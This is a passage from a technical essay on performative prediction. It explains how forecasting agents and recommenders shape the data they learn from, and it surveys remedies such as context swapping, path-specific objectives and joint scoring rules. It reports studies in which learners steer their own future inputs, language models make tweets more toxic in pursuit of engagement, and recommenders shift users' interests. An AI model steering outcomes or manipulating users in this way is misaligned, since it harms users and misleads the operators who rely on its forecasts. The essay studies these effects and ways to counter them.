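With L = 0.5 and d = 0.1, full retraining (α = 1) gives a lag of 0.4 and a variance of 1.33σ². Cutting α to 0.2 raises the lag to 2 and lowers the variance to 0.21σ². The best α depends on how noisy the feed is. The average squared error, which is the squared lag plus the variance, is lowest at an α of about 0.6 when σ = 1 and about 0.14 when σ = 10.

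| L | α | Lag | Rounds behind | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00σ² |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.11σ² |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.33σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 0.21σ² |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.26σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 1.01σ² |

Changing α reduces one error but increases the other, whereas lowering a positive L reduces both. Agents with L = 0.9 can reduce their variance to that of fully retrained agents outside any loop, but only by falling 50 rounds behind.

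A self-defeating loop reduces both errors as long as the agents don't over-correct. With L = −3 and α = 0.25, the lag is 0.025 and the variance is 0.06σ². At α = 0.49, just below the stability limit, the variance rises to 3.06σ².

### Correcting for the agents' own influence

The lag formula measures the distance to the settled forecast, not to real demand. At L = 0.5 the settled forecast is twice what customers want, so faster updating only brings the agents to the wrong figure sooner.

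Agents that knew their influence could subtract it from the feed and forecast what remains, but in a population each agent has to subtract everyone's influence. When customers want 100, the forecasts of the nine agents with influences of 0.1 each settle at 1,000. They settle at 500 if each agent subtracts only its own effect, and at 100 if each subtracts the effect of all nine.

With eleven agents, the forecasts grow without limit, and they still rise by 100 a round if each agent subtracts only its own effect. If each agent instead subtracts the whole population's effect, but estimates L as 1.0 when it is really 1.1, the forecasts settle at 111. A rough estimate of the agents' collective influence is therefore more useful than exact knowledge of each agent's own. An operator could estimate this collective influence by adding the same random noise to all the agents' forecasts and measuring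 the response.

### When a lower loss means a different world

Subtracting influence makes sense if the operator wants to know what customers would buy without the agents. An agent that tries to match its predictions to actual outcomes has another option, which is to change the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues measure success at this by the performative risk, a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

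PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. In their coin example, where the model predicts ½ + θ for a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, the average squared loss works out as

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). A model fitted to coins that no prediction has influenced has θ = μ, and the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the three compare as follows.

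| Model | θ | Predicted heads | Actual heads | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the coins' bias, predicting 83.3% heads when they land heads 76.7% of the time. This error adds 0.0044 to the loss, but the prediction also makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict, which subtracts 0.0086 compared with the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower.

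*Performative Power* (2022) makes the same distinction for companies. A company can fit its model to past data, or it can choose a model by anticipating how the population will respond, which helps only if the company has enough influence. This limits steering in a population of agents that share influence. Suppose ten forecasters share the influence that one had in the coin example, and each accounts only for its own tenth. They settle at θ = 0.256, close to the stable model. If one developer trained all ten to lower their joint loss, they would return to 0.33.

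A low loss also doesn't make an outcome good. Perdomo proves that a forecaster's predictions can match the outcomes perfectly, and be stable, yet have the highest performative risk of all the alternatives. In an extreme case, a student who is told that they have a probability p of passing an exam then passes with probability p. Every prediction is accurate, but a prediction of 50% has the highest squared loss, ¼, while 0% and 100% both have a loss of zero. Minimising the loss therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer that the student passes. Perdomo notes that a designer can write the preferred outcome into the loss, which makes steering an explicit goal.

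Optimality is also harder to check than stability. Retraining on current data can confirm that a model is stable, but those data generally don't show how a different model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population negates them. An app whose existing users follow its advice could look accurate on their data but fail with everyone else.

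### Hidden incentives

A system may learn to influence its own future inputs even if nobody gave it that goal. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it, and they showed in 2020 that changing the training method can make a learner start acting on such an incentive.

In the simplest test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the most accurate prediction for each. But predicting above 0.5 for the second number removed all randomness from the first in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent, which lowers only the current loss, kept both predictions at zero.

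The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to predict above 0.5 got easier data later, so they scored better and were copied more often. In large populations, the models often ended up steering their later data, even though the loss function had not changed.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move.

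| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more reward than cooperating in the current round, so an agent that counts only immediate reward should always defect. Constant cooperation gives more reward in the long run (0 per round, compared with −½ for constant defection), and population-based training often produced it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs without a population. An agent that usually repeats its last move cooperates mostly after having cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

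Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so when one learner steers its copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. This brought behaviour back close to normal in both tests, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in one setting with ten learners.

It didn't work in a simulated news service, where showing users a topic made them more interested in it. Population-based training improved accuracy there but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

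All of these environments were guaranteed to reward steering, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often agents in real systems could benefit from it. But the selection step is common practice. A company that runs fifty agents and each month replaces the worst performers with copies of the best is doing population-based training, even if it doesn't call it that.

### Chasing engagement

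Language-model agents can adapt to feedback without an outer selection step, because they can revise their outputs in response to reactions they caused. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) named the resulting failure in *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking*. Over repeated rounds, an agent does better on its stated objective while the side effects get worse, and its weights never change. In one experiment, GPT-4 rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

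Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, reran the tweet task with four models. Toxicity rose over the rounds in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. Random variation alone would produce a rise in about half of runs, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, although a test of the average trend was significant for all four models. GPT-3.5 judged how engaging the tweets were, so the agents were adapting to a model's judgments, and real readers might reward something else.

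Wan and colleagues also had several agents compete, with each one reading the most engaging tweet of the previous round. With GPT-4, toxicity rose in 69% of these runs, compared with 76% when the agent worked alone. With GPT-3.5, it rose in 50%, compared with 55% alone. They describe the GPT-4 result as strong reinforcement of harmful side effects. The experiment extends the finding to a shared loop, but it doesn't show that a shared loop is worse.

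Their remedy has the model list safety constraints before it starts, generate several candidates, combine the best ones and rewrite the worst. With GPT-4, toxicity increased in 37% of runs, a smaller share than without the remedy. On simulated tasks with software tools, GPT-4's unsafe behaviour fell from 22% of runs to 7% according to one table and to 0.7% according to another. With three candidates per step, the method used nearly five times as much text per task.

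Training on engagement can have similar effects, but not reliably. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the social media posts that simulated readers preferred. With their stronger method, Qwen's posts beat those of the original model in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4% of comparisons, while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In the sales and election tasks, both models produced more misleading or inflammatory content. There was only one round of training, so the models never learned from an audience that their earlier posts had changed.

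### Removing the reason to steer

Designers can try to keep an agent responsive to the world without rewarding it for changing certain parts of it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring each action as if a protected part of the world had developed as it would have under some default action. The score then excludes any reward the agent could get by changing the protected part.

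They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if the person stays where they are, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. This agent still adapts to changes it did not cause, which an agent with a low update rate would do only slowly.

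Farquhar and colleagues also tried the objective in Krueger's simulated news service, treating users' interests as the protected part. Interests drifted less than with ordinary population-based training. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end, because it made the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender keeps showing users the same topics. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift.

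Removing an incentive to cause drift therefore doesn't remove the drift. In the ten-shop example, none of the agents gains by inflating the sales feed, but the feed climbs anyway. The method also requires knowing how the protected part would have developed under the default action. Without further assumptions, experiments can establish this only one step ahead, so the designer usually needs a simulation or a rule of thumb.

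A penalty can address drift whatever its cause. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a simulated recommender to maximise the sum of three scores:

- users' engagement with what it showed them
- the engagement that the same items would have had under the users' initial preferences
- the engagement that they would have had under the preferences users develop when recommendations are random.

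Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the sum of the scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The recommender was trained on that sum, so the increase is less impressive than it looks. The 30% loss of engagement, which the paper calls slight, better indicates what a company would have to give up. The simulation also made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that manipulation would be rewarded.

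The penalty still worked when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past behaviour, which is all a real company would have. The learned model understated the problem, scoring the unpenalised recommender at 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as a user discovering a new interest, because their list of safe shifts is incomplete.

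### Forecasters that compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes one incentive to steer, and does not require modelling what would have happened otherwise. A decision-maker asks forecasters what would follow from each possible action, then chooses an action. Only the chosen action has a result, so a single forecaster can gain by talking the decision-maker out of actions with unpredictable results.

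Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it forecasts both actions honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it says that A has a 20% chance and forecasts B honestly, the decision-maker picks B and the expected score rises to −0.56.

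Hudson instead gives each of two or more forecasters its own score minus the average score of the others:

S_i = s(p_i, q) − average of s(p_j, q) over all j ≠ i

where p_i is forecaster i's prediction for the chosen action, q is the true distribution and s is an ordinary score that rewards honesty. Moving the decision from A to B now gains nothing, because it makes the task easier for everyone. Lying about A can also be costly. If the decision-maker trusts the more favourable forecast for each action, an honest rival's 50% keeps A in place, and the forecaster that said 20% expects a score of −0.22.

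Hudson proves that, under this rule, the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium and all forecasts for that action are honest. No scoring rule that treats all forecasters alike and all outcomes alike can achieve this unless the scores add up to a constant. In a simulation with eight actions, models trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, both accuracy across actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Training with the competitive score also removed steering that a model had already learned.

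The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but language models share many errors. Forecasters that make the same mistake all score zero, so the rule doesn't penalize shared errors. The rule also requires a decision-maker who chooses among defined actions, which rules out cases like thousands of drivers reading a traffic forecast or ten shops reading the same feed.

### Influence worth keeping

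Many predictions are meant to influence what they predict, so removing all of that influence would defeat their purpose. Perdomo calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since people predict illness in order to prevent it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a fastest-route forecast that becomes wrong because drivers follow it. Even that forecast may have shortened the average journey by drawing drivers off busier roads.

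Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between an appraisal view, on which a forecast's influence can be valuable, and a mitigation view, on which modellers should try to counteract it. They report Khosrowi's objection that following the appraisal view can let a modeller's values undermine a forecast's credibility, while following the mitigation view can lose real benefits.

Forecasting the outcome of each possible action avoids part of this conflict. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of returning to hospital without follow-up care and a 10% chance with it, and the hospital offers follow-up whenever the forecast is at least 30%. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of 30% or more leads to follow-up and a risk of 10%, while a lower forecast leads to no follow-up and a risk of 40%. A forecast of "40% without follow-up, 10% with it" is right in either case, and the hospital can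 use it to decide whether to offer follow-up.

Krueger and colleagues mention a real case of this confusion. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on that prediction would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Someone still has to decide which influence to keep. In the news service, Farquhar and colleagues shielded users' interests from the recommender's influence but let it win their loyalty by serving them well. Another designer could choose differently, and measuring accuracy would not settle which choice was right. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) warns that monitoring may reveal an effect only after it has done harm, so it is risky to leave the decision until after deployment.

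The responses act on different things, so an operator can combine them. For each response, the table lists what it damps, what delays or other drawbacks it brings, and when it backfires.

| Response | What it damps | What it slows or costs | When it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower updating or longer memory | Noise and over-correction | Response to real change | The world changes fast, or L is above 1 and the delay hides a runaway loop |
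| Faster memory decay | Errors from outdated records | Averaging out of noise | Agents wrote most of the recent data |
| Adding anchor data | Collective influence and model collapse | Collecting the data takes time and money | The agents have already influenced the "outside" data |
| Weighting by provenance | The agents' share of what they read | Learning from other agents | Labels are wrong, or people's behaviour already reflects the forecasts |
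| Diversity constraints | Errors that agents share | Early accuracy and agreement | The task needs coordination, or nonsense counts as diverse |
| Drift detection | Drift that the test can register | Nothing until an alarm, which may come late | The reference moves with the data, or the operator retrains on influenced data |
| Subtracting collective influence | The loop itself | Measuring L | Each agent subtracts only its own effect |
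| Context swapping | The gain from steering | Early learning | Better accuracy causes more drift |
| Path-specific objectives | The incentive to change protected parts of the world | Rewards that depend on changing them | The drift is a side effect that needs no incentive |
| Penalties on induced shifts | Shifts away from a chosen baseline | Engagement, and some harmless change | The baseline rules out changes that people want |
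| Joint scoring rules | The incentive to distort advice | Running several forecasters | The forecasters share the same errors |
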